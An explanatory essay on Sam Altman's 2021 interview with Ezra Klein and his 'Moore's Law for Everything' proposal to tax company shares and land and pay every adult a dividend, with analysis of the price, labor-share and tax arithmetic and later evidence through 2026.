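# Sam Altman's 2021 Ezra Klein Interview on AI, Trillionaires and Political Power

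## The 2021 interview and the essay it discussed

On June 11, 2021, Sam Altman, chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, was a guest on The New York Times' interview podcast *The Ezra Klein Show*. He and Klein discussed "Moore's Law for Everything," an essay Altman (2021) had published online on March 16. The essay argued that AI would do more and more of the work people now do, that most goods would become very cheap as a result, and that income and power would move from workers to owners. To keep most people from ending up worse off, Altman wanted the United States to tax large companies and land and pay the proceeds to every adult citizen. Klein pressed him on the problem that whoever gets rich from AI also gets the power to block the tax.

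Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015. He also ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds young start-ups, until 2019, when he became OpenAI's chief executive. Apart from a brief removal in 2023, he has held the job ever since, including when he appeared at an Amazon conference in December 2026 (Moore, 2026, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, TechRadar). Klein co-founded the news site Vox before joining the Times as a columnist in 2021.

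Altman was running an AI company when he proposed taxing such companies. He thanks 33 people for reading drafts of the essay, including Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the economist Tyler Cowen.

### What AI could do in 2021

The conversation took place almost eighteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, the company was still only preparing to test a monthly subscription for it. The best-known AI system of mid-2021 was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had learned from a huge quantity of writing to continue whatever text a user typed in. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and had learned from 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes for its predecessor, GPT-2. Those figures come from *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations,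 and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a record of a discussion among researchers. The participants found it remarkable that new abilities had come simply from enlarging the model and its training data, and several expected further improvement from much larger models.

GPT-3 impressed them with its ability to learn a task from examples. A user could type in a few solved cases followed by a new one, and GPT-3 would often pick up the pattern without further training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, OpenAI's researchers reported that it correctly answered 64.3% of the questions on a trivia test with no examples and 71.2% with a few, without looking anything up. They also reported tasks on which it struggled even with examples. Language models were generally weak at mathematics. In the month of Altman's essay, *Measuring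 Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, a difficult test for models of that time.

GPT-3 was already a business, though. Nine days after the essay, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that more than 300 applications were using the model and that it was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, the equivalent of something like fifty thousand books. Altman's verdict on the AI of the time was "still primitive, but the trendlines are clear," and most of the essay depends on the second half of that sentence. He was extrapolating from a trend, and nobody in 2021 could have pointed to a machine and said that it was about to replace a lawyer.

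### Altman's argument, link by link

Altman argues that as AI does more of the work, goods become cheap and income and power move from labor to capital, so taxes on companies and land must then spread the gains.

Altman predicted that within five years, programs would read legal documents and give medical advice. Within ten, they would do assembly-line work and maybe become companions, and in the decades after that they would do almost everything, including scientific discovery. He expected the pace to pick up because smart machines would help people make smarter ones. The first deadline fell in March 2026. In a talk that month, Altman described entrepreneurs in India who were trying to build companies with no staff and leaving the legal work to AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). Although this is Altman's own account and describes only attempts,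 his date for legal documents looks about right.

The end point of this development is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. OpenAI's stated purpose is to develop AGI for the benefit of everyone. In early 2022, the research group GovAI held a seminar on the essay, with a transcript published as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Altman said there that scaling up language models would probably not lead to AGI by itself, and that he was not sure of a timeline. The economic argument begins to apply before AGI, however, because a system that does half of a paralegal's work for very little money is enough to affect what paralegals earn.

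Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which makes computing steadily cheaper. Altman asks his readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing also halving every two years for decades. At that rate, a price would fall to 1/32 of its starting level in ten years. He argues that AI would lower prices because labor is the main cost at many stages of making and delivering things, and AI would supply that labor for much less.

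Marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, makes this at least conceivable. Training a large model is very expensive, but the developer pays for it once. Each additional answer takes a little computing time and some electricity. A law firm that wants a person to read one more contract has to pay for another hour of work, and the thousandth contract takes about as long as the first.

At the GovAI seminar, Altman made the more modest claim that the cost of *intelligence* would halve about every two years. This is much easier to believe than the essay's version, since a house requires timber and land as well as intelligence.

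Cheap labor benefits employers at the expense of workers. Economists track how income is divided using the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, or income-producing assets, which in Altman's essay are mainly company shares and land. Altman expects the balance to shift toward owners, and in the essay's third sentence he describes this as a shift in "power." He adds that most people will end up worse off than they are today if public policy does not adapt.

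The idea that most people would be worse off is slightly at odds with the promise that everything will get cheaper year after year. Both can be true only if paychecks shrink faster than prices, or if some necessities stay expensive. Land is the obvious candidate, and Altman expects its price to rise.

Altman had not softened this view by the March 2026 talk, where he said that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labor and capital, and that this balance changes once it is hard to "outwork a GPU," the kind of chip that AI runs on.

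If wages are shrinking as a source of income, a government that relies on income tax is taxing the wrong thing. Altman would tax capital instead. His proposed American Equity Fund would tax big companies and private land each year and pay every citizen over 18. The fund resembles universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) calls Altman "a longtime proponent" of UBI. Unlike UBI, the fund would pay partly in company shares, and the payment would rise and fall with the value of the country's companies and land. Altman wants people to own a piece of the economy. He told the GovAI audience that someone who gets $3,000 in cash will resent Jeff Bezos when Amazon's shares go up, while someone who gets a share of Amazon will be pleased.

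By May 2026, Axios reported, Altman had come to favor "universal basic compute," which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed sum of money. Although he had published tax rates in 2021, he said in March 2026 of the changing balance between labor and capital, "I don't think anyone knows what to do."

### Klein's reply

The forecasts about work, prices and income could all come true without anyone deciding that they should, but somebody has to pass the tax. Altman includes a condition to this effect in his essay, writing that the AI revolution will make the country rich enough to meet everybody's needs "if we as a society manage it responsibly."

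Klein built the interview on that clause. He wrote in the episode notes that it was what had struck him about the essay, and that politics would determine whether the result was a "post-scarcity utopia" or a "feudal dystopia." He agreed with Altman that systems like the ones in the essay would create enormous wealth, and that wealth and power were already shifting toward owners, but he doubted that the technology would arrive as fast as Altman thought. This doubt weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because a slow shift from labor to capital raises the same question of who gets taxed, with more time to answer it.

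Klein thinks the hard part is getting the tax enacted. Altman's plan would tax the gains of the people who are gaining the most, when they have more money than ever to spend on resisting it. In the notes, Klein asks whether they will volunteer to be taxed or "fight it tooth-and-nail."

Klein also tells the story more harshly than Altman does. *The A.I. Revolution, Trillionaires and the Future of Political Power*, a July blog post (Bownds, 2021), reproduces parts of Klein's introduction, in which AI drives the price of a lot of labor "to basically zero" and many people lose their jobs. In the episode notes, the wealth comes largely from "destroying countless jobs," which Klein presents as something Altman admits. Altman does write in the essay that the price of many kinds of labor will fall toward zero, but he also expects people to find new jobs, as they have after earlier technological revolutions,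 even if many of those jobs produce little economic value as people now measure it. Klein's gloss is a fair reading of where falling wages might lead, but it is not quite what Altman wrote.

### What is in the essay and what is in the interview

The figures that people quote most appear in the essay but not in the interview. They are the 2.5% yearly tax rates and the dividend of about $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults, which Altman expected the fund to be able to pay after a decade.

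Trillionaires and the dispute over political power come up only in the interview. The closest the essay comes to mentioning trillionaires is Altman's formula of "a floor for everyone in exchange for a ceiling for no one," which leaves room for them. He deals with the politics briefly in the essay, predicting that the system will be "enormously popular" and that politicians who take it up early will be popular too. Under Klein's questioning he was less sure, and allowed that there might be a "big bug in my thinking."

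By his own account, Altman did not hold firmly to the plan. He offered the fund in the essay "in the spirit of a conversation starter." At the 2022 seminar he told GovAI's audience to take his technological predictions seriously but said that his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad." When Klein asked in the interview whether intelligent machines would be off colonizing the universe in 30 years, Altman answered that he believed it would happen someday, and that this seemed "way more important than the tax rate or most other things." He stands behind his forecasts about work and wages, so refuting the 2.5% figure does little to weaken his position. If those forecasts are right, the problem that the tax was meant to solve remains.

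Klein and Altman also discussed competition with China, whether AI systems could suffer, and whether anyone should build general AI at all. Altman had treated that last question as settled in the essay, where he twice calls what is coming "unstoppable."

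## How cheap AI labor would lower prices and shift income to owners

Altman's main example of a falling price is a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour. Once a company has trained a model, he says in the New York Times transcript of the interview, the answer a client used to buy from that lawyer might cost "a couple of cents of electricity," or about 1/50,000 of the lawyer's hourly rate. A programmer who charges $200 an hour would face the same competition.

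The answer costs the company running the model two cents, but the client pays whatever that company charges. A company with no rivals could charge $900 and still take the lawyer's clients. Prices approach marginal cost only when several sellers compete, and Klein pointed out that very few groups could afford to build the largest models. Altman expected a handful of developers to build general models and many smaller firms to adapt them to medicine, law and other fields. He also allowed that the general models might get good enough at everything to make the adapting unnecessary, in which case low prices would depend on competition among the handful of developers.

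In the essay, Altman applies the same reasoning to a house. Suppose robots build it on land the buyer already owns, using solar power and materials they mine and refine on site. The house then costs about as much as renting the robots, and the rent falls too if other robots built those robots. Having robots build the robots matters a lot because wages enter the price of a house many times over. The buyer pays the carpenter, the sawmill worker who cut the timber, and the people who made the saw.

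### How far prices could fall

A price that halves every two years falls by about 29% a year. At that rate, a $400,000 house would cost $12,500 after ten years and about $390 after twenty.

Free labor alone cannot make prices halve every two years, the pace of Moore's law. If wages make up 60% of a product's cost and drop to zero, the price falls by 60%, but only once. At the pace of Moore's law, the price would fall that far in less than three years and then keep falling. For free labor alone to cut the price 32-fold, as ten years of Moore's law would, wages would have to be about 97% of the cost.

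The labor share roughly measures how much of the average product's price goes to wages, since the final price is about the sum of the incomes people earned by making it. In American business outside farming, workers received 52.8% of income in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). If all wages disappeared and nothing else changed, the average price would fall by slightly more than half, but Altman's scenario requires prices to keep halving for decades. Cheaper machines would lower prices further, because the price of machines also includes wages. Beyond that, materials, energy and land would have to get cheaper, or AI would have to find ways to use less of them. Altman's robots mine their own materials and run on solar power, which would meet part of this requirement if the land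 they mined were free to use.

The essay's assumption about land prices undercuts its case for cheaper housing. Altman assumes that the value of privately held land in the United States, about $30 trillion in 2021, will roughly double in a decade, because land is "one of the few truly finite assets." Suppose the $400,000 house consists of a $250,000 building and a $150,000 plot. After ten years of Moore's law for the building and Altman's forecast for the plot, the building costs about $7,800 and the plot $300,000. The total has fallen by 23%, compared with 97% if Moore's law applied to everything. The large price drop in the example therefore depends mostly on the condition "on land you already own," which most people who can't afford a house don't meet.

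Altman has since partly allowed for this. According to thenote.app's summary of *Three Observations*, his February 2025 blog post, he expected many goods to become dramatically cheaper but thought luxury goods and "limited resources" might become more expensive.

### Klein's objections on housing, health care and college

Cheaper construction doesn't help people who can't get permission to build. Klein called housing "primarily a zoning problem," meaning that local rules on what people may build keep homes scarce. He saw regulatory obstacles in health care too. Altman agreed that technology was "necessary, but not sufficient" and would struggle if the policy was wrong. For housing, he proposed that people build in cities that allow new homes if San Francisco will not, since remote work lets them keep their jobs when they move.

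Klein replied that he makes the same argument when he is in a "technoskeptic kind of mood": we already have the technology but lack the political will. Altman's answer is better than it sounds, since remote work lets people swap expensive land for cheap land, and land is the part of the price that robots can't bring down. But AI has done very little to make remote work possible, and the answer is hard to reconcile with a forecast that land will double in value.

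Altman was more confident about college. He said students were paying $75,000 a year to sit at home on Zoom and were noticing that they could watch better lectures elsewhere. He expected the prestige of a top degree to last longer. That is a large exception, because students who are paying for the degree will keep paying however cheap lectures become.

Klein's strongest objection was about lawyers. People consult a lawyer for an answer, but also because they might get sued if they act without one. Courts and regulators decide when it is safe to rely on a machine's answer, and a better model doesn't settle that question. Altman agreed and predicted that a human lawyer would still sign off but would work 10 or 100 times more efficiently, without today's staff of researchers. An answer that cost $1,000 might then cost $100 or $10, still far more than two cents, and the researchers would lose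 their jobs. Klein thought arrangements like this would soften the upheaval, and he suspected that AI would be able to do many jobs long before it was allowed to do them.

Klein questioned whether a lower price was the right goal for health care. He said it might be fine for the country to spend 40% of its income on medicine if everyone lived in good health to 200. A very good medical AI could raise total spending by giving people more treatments worth buying. Altman agreed that price was an imperfect measure.

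### The work that is hardest to automate

Economists make a more general version of Klein's point. If constructing a building takes ten equally expensive steps and AI makes nine of them free, the price falls by 90%, and the tenth step accounts for all of what remains. Similarly, an economy's growth slows to the pace of whatever essential work still needs people.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, calls this "bottleneck" work. His examples include growing food, building shelter, producing energy and advancing science. An economy can't keep growing unless it gets more of these. Otherwise, their price rises without limit. He calls all other work, such as hospitality or the arts, "supplementary" because people value it but growth doesn't depend on it. Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, argues that the bottlenecks are temporary.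 He assumes that AGI can do any job with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Under these assumptions, automating every bottleneck eventually becomes worthwhile, and the economy grows as fast as its stock of computers.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) challenges the assumption about physical work. Moving around and handling objects is easy for people but very demanding for machines, while the reverse is true of mathematics. If automating physical bottlenecks takes enough compute, people could go on doing that work for a very long time and would keep a share of the growing income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a different bottleneck, in which the scarce work is checking what AI systems produce and accepting liability for it, as in Klein's example of the lawyer.

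Restrepo's conclusion follows from his premises, so the disagreement is about how soon those premises will hold. Altman's robot-built house would be possible only if they held for construction, which is one of the most physical kinds of work.

### Why workers could keep their jobs and lose power

As in the essay, Altman told Klein that people would find new jobs, because the human desire for "ever sillier kinds of status" has no limit. He also expected labor to lose power. Both forecasts could be true, because people can find new jobs and still have less bargaining power.

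A worker's bargaining power depends on what the employer would do if the worker left. A client who loses a $1,000-an-hour lawyer today has to find another one at a similar price. If an AI gives the same answer for a few cents, the lawyer may still have plenty of work but can no longer charge $1,000 an hour. Some of the difference goes to clients as lower prices, and the rest goes to whoever owns the model, the chips and the land under the data center.

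In Restrepo's model, once AI can do all the bottleneck work, a worker earns at most what it would cost to do the same job with compute. If replacing the entire workforce would take 100 units of compute and the economy's data centers hold 100 units, workers get half of all income. With 900 units in the data centers they get 10%, and with 9,900 they get 1%. Their inflation-adjusted pay is the same in all three cases, and all the growth goes to the owners of the computers.

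That point is a long way off if replacing a person takes as much compute as a human brain uses. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and a brain 10^16 to 10^18, so all the computers on Earth equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. But an AI may need far less compute than a brain uses to draft a contract. In that case, the upper limit on a lawyer's wage is lower, and the wage reaches it sooner.

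Restrepo is more optimistic about wages than Altman, who wrote that most people would end up worse off without a change in policy. Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could always set up a separate economy without AI and earn what they used to earn. A competitive market would therefore have to offer them at least that much as a group. The argument fails if AI companies have bid up the price of the land and energy that a separate economy would need, but Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of both. His result also covers only total wages, so Altman could still be right that most people would end up worse off. If AI learns new jobs in sudden jumps, Restrepo expects some workers to take abrupt pay cuts while others, whose jobs it can't do yet, earn a premium.

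### Forecasts and evidence since 2021

Altman's forecasts about the technology have held up well. He told Klein that within ten years people would be able to ask an AI for a contract, a diagnosis, a flight booking, a short film or a computer program. By late 2026, more than four years before that deadline, AI systems were doing all of these with varying quality. The essay's forecast that robots would do assembly-line work runs to March 2031.

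The price of AI itself has also fallen, much faster than the halving every two years that Altman imagined for all goods in the essay. In *Three Observations*, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), he put the fall at "about 10x every 12 months" for a given level of ability, or a halving about every three and a half months. Altman sells AI, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, this is the one large fall in price that clearly comes from AI.

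Consumer prices have risen since the interview. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' index for all items stood at 273.003 in July 2021, a month after the interview, according to InBusinessPHX's *CPI for All Items Rises 0.5% in July*. It had reached 337.511 by October 2026, according to the bureau's *Consumer Price Index* (2026). Shopping that cost $100 in 2021 therefore cost about $124. If Moore's law for everything had begun that summer, the same shopping would have cost $16. Altman never said that the halving would begin at once, but AI that can draft a contract has so far had no visible effect on grocery prices.

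Housing, medical care and college, the three expensive things that he and Klein discussed, have not become cheap either. In the year to May 2026, the cost of shelter rose 3.4% and medical care 2.6%, while prices overall rose 4.2%, according to *Inflation Consumer Price Index CPI MAY 2026* (2026). College comes closest to what Altman predicted. Tuition at public colleges rose more slowly than inflation for four academic years in a row, Watson reports in *College Tuition Rises Above Inflation for First Time in Five Years*. AI is unlikely to have caused this, because the run started in 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed, and ended in 2025–26, when students had much better AI tutors than in 2021.

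There is also little evidence of job losses. The Yale Budget Lab found no significant change in the mix of occupations or the length of unemployment between ChatGPT's release and November 2025, according to 3DTested. In Canada, the proportion of businesses using AI doubled to 12%, but only 6% of those, or less than 1% of all Canadian businesses, had cut jobs because of it, according to official statistics reported by Money.ca. Both sets of figures stop in 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

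Altman has changed his mind about how quickly AI will displace workers. In February 2026 he said that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but that there was also "some real displacement by AI" (Rogelberg, 2026). By May he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs, having expected AI to eliminate more of them by then. He said his team had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). He now thought that people cared more about dealing with other people than he had realized. OpenAI was preparing to go public, which gave him a reason to sound reassuring, but the employment figures supported his view. He still expected customer-support work to largely disappear, according to The Next Web's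 *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*.

Altman's most recent remarks, from October 2026, are less reassuring. He told an audience at Stanford that huge numbers of tasks will be "done better, cheaper, and faster by AI," and that AI will take over "wide swaths" of today's jobs entirely, though more slowly than many people expect (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*).

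In *Three Observations*, Altman still warned that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up." Labor's share of US income has been falling. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which American workers receive less than half.

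Altman predicted this combination of steady employment and a shrinking labor share, but most of the decline happened too early for AI to have caused it. The share was 63.9% in early 2000 according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026), which uses a Bureau of Labor Statistics measure that gives a different number because it covers only nonfarm business. It began falling in 2001, the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Since 2010 it has mostly stayed between 54% and 57%, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). The latest figure, 52.8%, is about one point below the bottom of that range and four below the top. AI might explain some of that drop, but so might anything else that has raised profits faster than pay.

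## The American Equity Fund and its taxes on companies and land

Each year, every company above a certain valuation would give Altman's American Equity Fund new shares worth 2.5% of its market value, and owners of private land would pay the Fund 2.5% of the land's value in dollars. The Fund would distribute everything it collected to citizens, who could use their payments however they liked, except that they could not sell or borrow against future payments.

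Altman had held similar ideas since at least November 27, 2017, when, Quartz reported, he proposed giving every adult citizen a yearly share of US GDP. In *American Equity*, he wanted to start with a few hundred dollars a person and work up to 10–20% of GDP once GDP per person had doubled. He compared the idea to the Homestead Acts, which gave people land when farmland was the main route to wealth. He was vague about who would pay, though a footnote suggested taxing capital and labor at the same rates. His 2021 essay specified two taxes to fund the payments.

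### Why company shares and land

Altman proposed taxing companies' value rather than their profits because companies can disguise profits, postpone them or move them offshore, and because profits often have little to do with share price. Four months after Altman's essay, the Berkeley economists Saez and Zucman (2021) proposed a similar but much smaller tax in *A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock*. They point out that Amazon and Tesla became very valuable before they made large profits, so a tax on value would have taxed them years earlier than a tax on profits.

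Altman prefers ownership to UBI because he believes wealth comes from owning things that compound. In the New York Times transcript, he says he only came to understand this after assuming as a child that people got rich from their salaries. A fixed monthly payment is more like a salary. He expected some form of UBI to happen but called it "a small part of the solution." William Gale, the Brookings Institution tax economist who discussed the essay with him at the GovAI seminar, thought the choice between shares and cash would matter little at first but might matter more over ten or twenty years, because people are more likely to keep shares than cash.

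The case for taxing land comes from Henry George, a 19th-century American political economist. A plot becomes more valuable when someone builds a train station nearby, or when employers and restaurants move in. The landowner did none of this, so George thought it fair for the community to take back some of the gain. A land value tax also excludes buildings, so it doesn't discourage construction the way a tax on buildings does, and it can't reduce the amount of land.

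Altman suggests that the Fund's two taxes might eventually replace most others, but his dividend would use up everything they raise. The government would still need money for schools, the army and Medicaid, and falling wages would shrink income tax revenue. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI warned in an April 2026 policy paper that AI could drain the wage and payroll taxes that fund the safety net, and proposed relying more on taxes on corporate income and capital gains. In 2021, Altman had rejected corporate income as a tax base because he thought it was too easy to hide.

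### The dividend, and how far asset prices would fall

Altman starts with $50 trillion of American companies and $30 trillion of private land, and assumes that both double in ten years, to a total of $160 trillion. He then takes off 15%, because investors will pay less for assets that carry a new tax. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion raises $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, slightly more than the $13,500 given in the essay. About $8,500 of this would arrive as shares and $5,100 as cash.

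The Fund would collect the same percentage from everyone and pay everyone the same amount, so an adult who owned less than the average amount of taxed shares and land, $544,000 on these figures, would receive more each year than they paid. Someone with a $300,000 plot and no shares would pay $7,500 and receive $13,600. Most people would gain because ownership is so concentrated. Saez and Zucman estimate that the 1% of American adults with the highest incomes own about 30% of all listed shares.

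The weak number is the 15%, for which Altman gives no derivation. A standard way to price an asset is to divide its yearly income by the return investors require minus the rate at which the income grows:

price = income ÷ (required return − growth)

Suppose investors want a 9% annual return and an asset's income grows by 5% a year. The asset's price is its annual income divided by the difference, 4%, so an asset that earns $4 a year costs $100. An annual tax of 2.5% of the asset's value raises the divisor to 6.5%, which lowers the price by 38%, to about $62. The dividend falls to about $9,800.

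Saez and Zucman use a shortcut for their own tax of 0.2%, dividing it by a 4% discount rate to get a 5% fall in share prices. This works for small taxes, but at Altman's rate it would give 62.5%, which is too much, because the tax bill itself shrinks as the price falls. The full formula gives these results, if the assets would have been worth $160 trillion without the tax:

| Starting yield (income ÷ price) | Fall in value | Yearly dividend |
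|---|---|---|
| 2% | 56% | $7,100 |
| 4% | 38% | $9,800 |
| 6% | 29% | $11,300 |
| 14% | 15% | $13,600 |

Altman's 15% figure would require investors to be paying only about seven times an asset's yearly income, which is a very low price for American shares or land. The formula assumes that the tax is permanent, that investors believe it is, and that it doesn't change the asset's income or the return investors demand. If they thought Congress would repeal the tax in five years, prices would fall much less.

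If investors expect growth to be one percentage point higher every year, the 4% yield falls to 3% and the tax lowers asset values by 45% rather than 38%. But the assets are worth more before the tax, so the dividend rises to about $11,600. If AI instead made assets worth 2.7 times as much after ten years, rather than twice as much, the dividend would reach Altman's figure even with the 38% loss.

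He also writes that the drop would take only "a few years to recover." At the growth he assumes, companies and land would regain a 15% loss in a little over two years, but a 38% loss would take about seven. He welcomes the fall in land prices because it makes land more accessible. It would for people who can't raise a large sum up front, but the yearly cost of owning land would stay the same. Take a plot that brings in $6,000 a year and costs $150,000. With the tax it costs about $92,300, but the buyer owes $2,300 a year on it. Counting the 4% that the buyer's money could have earned elsewhere, owning the plot costs $6,000 a year with or without the tax.

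### How ownership would pass to the public

A company would pay by issuing new shares, which would dilute the existing owners' stake. A company with 1,000 shares would have to issue about 26 new ones to hand over 2.5% of itself. The original owners would keep 97.5% of the company after one year and 0.975 to the power *n* after *n* years. About 22% of the company would have passed to the public after ten years, and about half after 27.

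Saez and Zucman call this a gradual "socialization" of corporate wealth. Their 0.2% annual tax would take ten years to transfer 2%. They point out that American mutual funds charged their customers about 0.5% a year in 2018, so the tax would cost investors less than the fees they already paid. Altman's tax would cost five times as much as those fees. Saez and Zucman would have the government sell the shares and keep the money, while Altman would put the shares in citizens' accounts.

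### Ways around the taxes

Altman would still tax a company that moved abroad if it earned a large enough percentage of its revenue in America. When a member of the GovAI audience asked how this would work for Alphabet, Google's parent company, he answered that companies already have to report revenue by region. He hoped for one worldwide rate but admitted that this was "probably a pipe dream." Gale thought the international problem could be solved because the United States already taxes foreign companies on their American income. Saez and Zucman would tax companies in proportion to their share of sales in the United States, which is a better rule than a cutoff. A foreign company with 40% of its sales there would owe 1% a year at Altman's rate, and moving its headquarters would not reduce the tax on those sales.

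Companies could also stay private to avoid the tax. Altman would let private companies with more than $1 billion in revenue accrue the tax for a limited number of years until they went public, and pay in cash if they never did. Someone would have to value the company to set the cash payment. Payment in shares requires no valuation, because 2.5% of the shares is 2.5% of the company whatever it is worth. Saez and Zucman suggest letting private firms pay in shares too.

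Altman considered it a larger problem than offshoring that companies would have a reason to pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it, and he had no remedy. The Fund would take 2.5% of a company's value every year, including any value added by money it kept and invested, but not the money it paid out. If a new factory would return 8% before the tax and 5.5% after it, shareholders who can get 6% elsewhere will want the cash instead. Companies would also have a reason to borrow rather than sell shares, since Altman's plan doesn't tax debt. Saez and Zucman raise the same objection to their own plan and suggest taxing corporate bonds too.

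At the seminar Gale added that people would move their wealth into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman didn't mind, because a yacht doesn't keep making its owner richer. This is a fair reply about yachts, but it doesn't address the concern that the tax could lead companies to build fewer factories.

Land is difficult to value separately from the buildings on it. Altman suggests using federal assessors, or local ones whose valuations are checked against sale prices. If too many properties in an area sold for prices far from their official values, the government would reassess every property there. If that failed, he would tax land and buildings together at a lower rate, which would bring back the penalty on building that George's tax avoids. Landowners also need cash to pay the tax every year, and Saez and Zucman note that this makes property taxes among the most disliked.

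Voters might keep raising the rate to pay themselves more. To limit this, Altman would write the permitted range into the Constitution, and he says the company tax must stay well below companies' average growth rate. His assumption that companies will double in value in ten years implies growth of about 7% a year, so a 2.5% tax meets that condition.

### The phase-in

The full 2.5% would apply only once GDP had grown by 50% from the day the law passed. Altman expected AI to make this happen quickly. He noted that the economy had taken 13 years to grow by 50% to its 2019 level, which is true only before adjusting for inflation. US GDP rose from about $13.8 trillion in 2006 to about $21.5 trillion in 2019 in current dollars, but grew by only about a quarter in real terms.

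So inflation would count toward the target, which seems like a mistake in a plan meant to wait for AI to make the country richer. If Congress had passed the law when the essay came out, the baseline would have been a GDP of a little under $23 trillion a year. By the third quarter of 2025, GDP was about $31 trillion, up roughly 37% and on course to reach the 50% target in late 2026 or 2027. Real growth over the same period was only about 14%. At that pace, an inflation-adjusted target would not be met until about 2035.

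Altman promised that the $13,500 dividend would buy much more in a decade than in 2021, but after the first five years of inflation it bought only as much as about $10,900 had in 2021.

### What economists would tax

Anton Korinek, the University of Virginia economist who chaired the GovAI seminar, later worked out his own answer with a colleague in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). They distinguish between the normal return on an investment, the least that would persuade someone to make it, and rent, which is anything above that. Taxing the normal return discourages investment, but taxing rent doesn't. Land is their classic example of rent, so they support George's tax, and they expect it to become more valuable as income shifts from labor to capital.

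They are less keen on taxing company value, because such a tax falls on both normal returns and monopoly profits. They would mainly tax consumption as long as people still do most of the consuming. A permanent 25% tax on spending takes a fifth of the buying power of every dollar, including dollars the rich have already saved, and doesn't make saving less attractive than spending. They would tax normal returns only if evasion or other practical problems kept the consumption tax too low. Their model leaves out a lot, such as people who can't borrow, and they acknowledge that some experts would tax capital income anyway.

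Korinek and Lockwood's advice changes if AI systems come to own most of the capital and reinvest what they earn. A consumption tax would then raise little from those earnings, because the AI systems would spend hardly any of them on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood compare the AI-owned capital to a growing tree. The government has to harvest enough each year to keep people from being poor now, without slowing the tree's growth too much. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax on this capital is 1 − β, where β measures how much people value consumption next year compared with this year. The usual estimate of β is 0.96, which gives a rate of 4%, so Altman's 2.5% would be too low in that economy.

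They share Altman's liking for public ownership, but they would have the government use tax revenue to buy stakes in AI companies. The shares would pay little if AI disappointed and a lot if it transformed the economy, which is when income tax would be failing as a source of revenue. Fortune reported that by 2026 OpenAI was itself suggesting public wealth funds, which hold shares and other assets for a country's citizens.

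Other economists come closer to Altman's company tax. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, and suggests that this could happen soon. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of proposals, Bearer-Friend and Polcz want a tax on generative AI companies, payable in equity, which would make the public a part-owner. Robot taxes have less support. Gale told the GovAI seminar that he didn't know what a robot was, and that a washing machine might count as one. OpenAI's April 2026 paper nevertheless raises the idea of a tax on automated labor.

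### What people did with $1,000 a month

Altman helped fund an experiment with payments close to the size of his dividend. OpenResearch, a nonprofit, studied 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or modest incomes in Texas and Illinois. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 randomly chosen participants received $1,000 a month with no conditions, and the other 2,000 received $50. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

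Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that people who received the larger payments worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labor market. Their income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut back on work by a similar amount. Most of the freed time went to leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of people's jobs and no significant rise in new businesses. Recipients reported greater well-being than the comparison group in the first year, but not after that.

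Recipients spent most of the money. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports at least $310 a month in extra spending, more than half of it on food, rent and transport. After correcting for people's tendency to underreport what they spend, Bartik and colleagues estimated that recipients spent between 56 and 74 cents of every dollar. Recipients saved a little more but also borrowed more, and their net worth hardly changed. OpenResearch concluded that cash alone could not fix chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing. Altman had made a similar point in the essay, writing that redistribution won't work if the cost of housing, health care and education keeps soaring.

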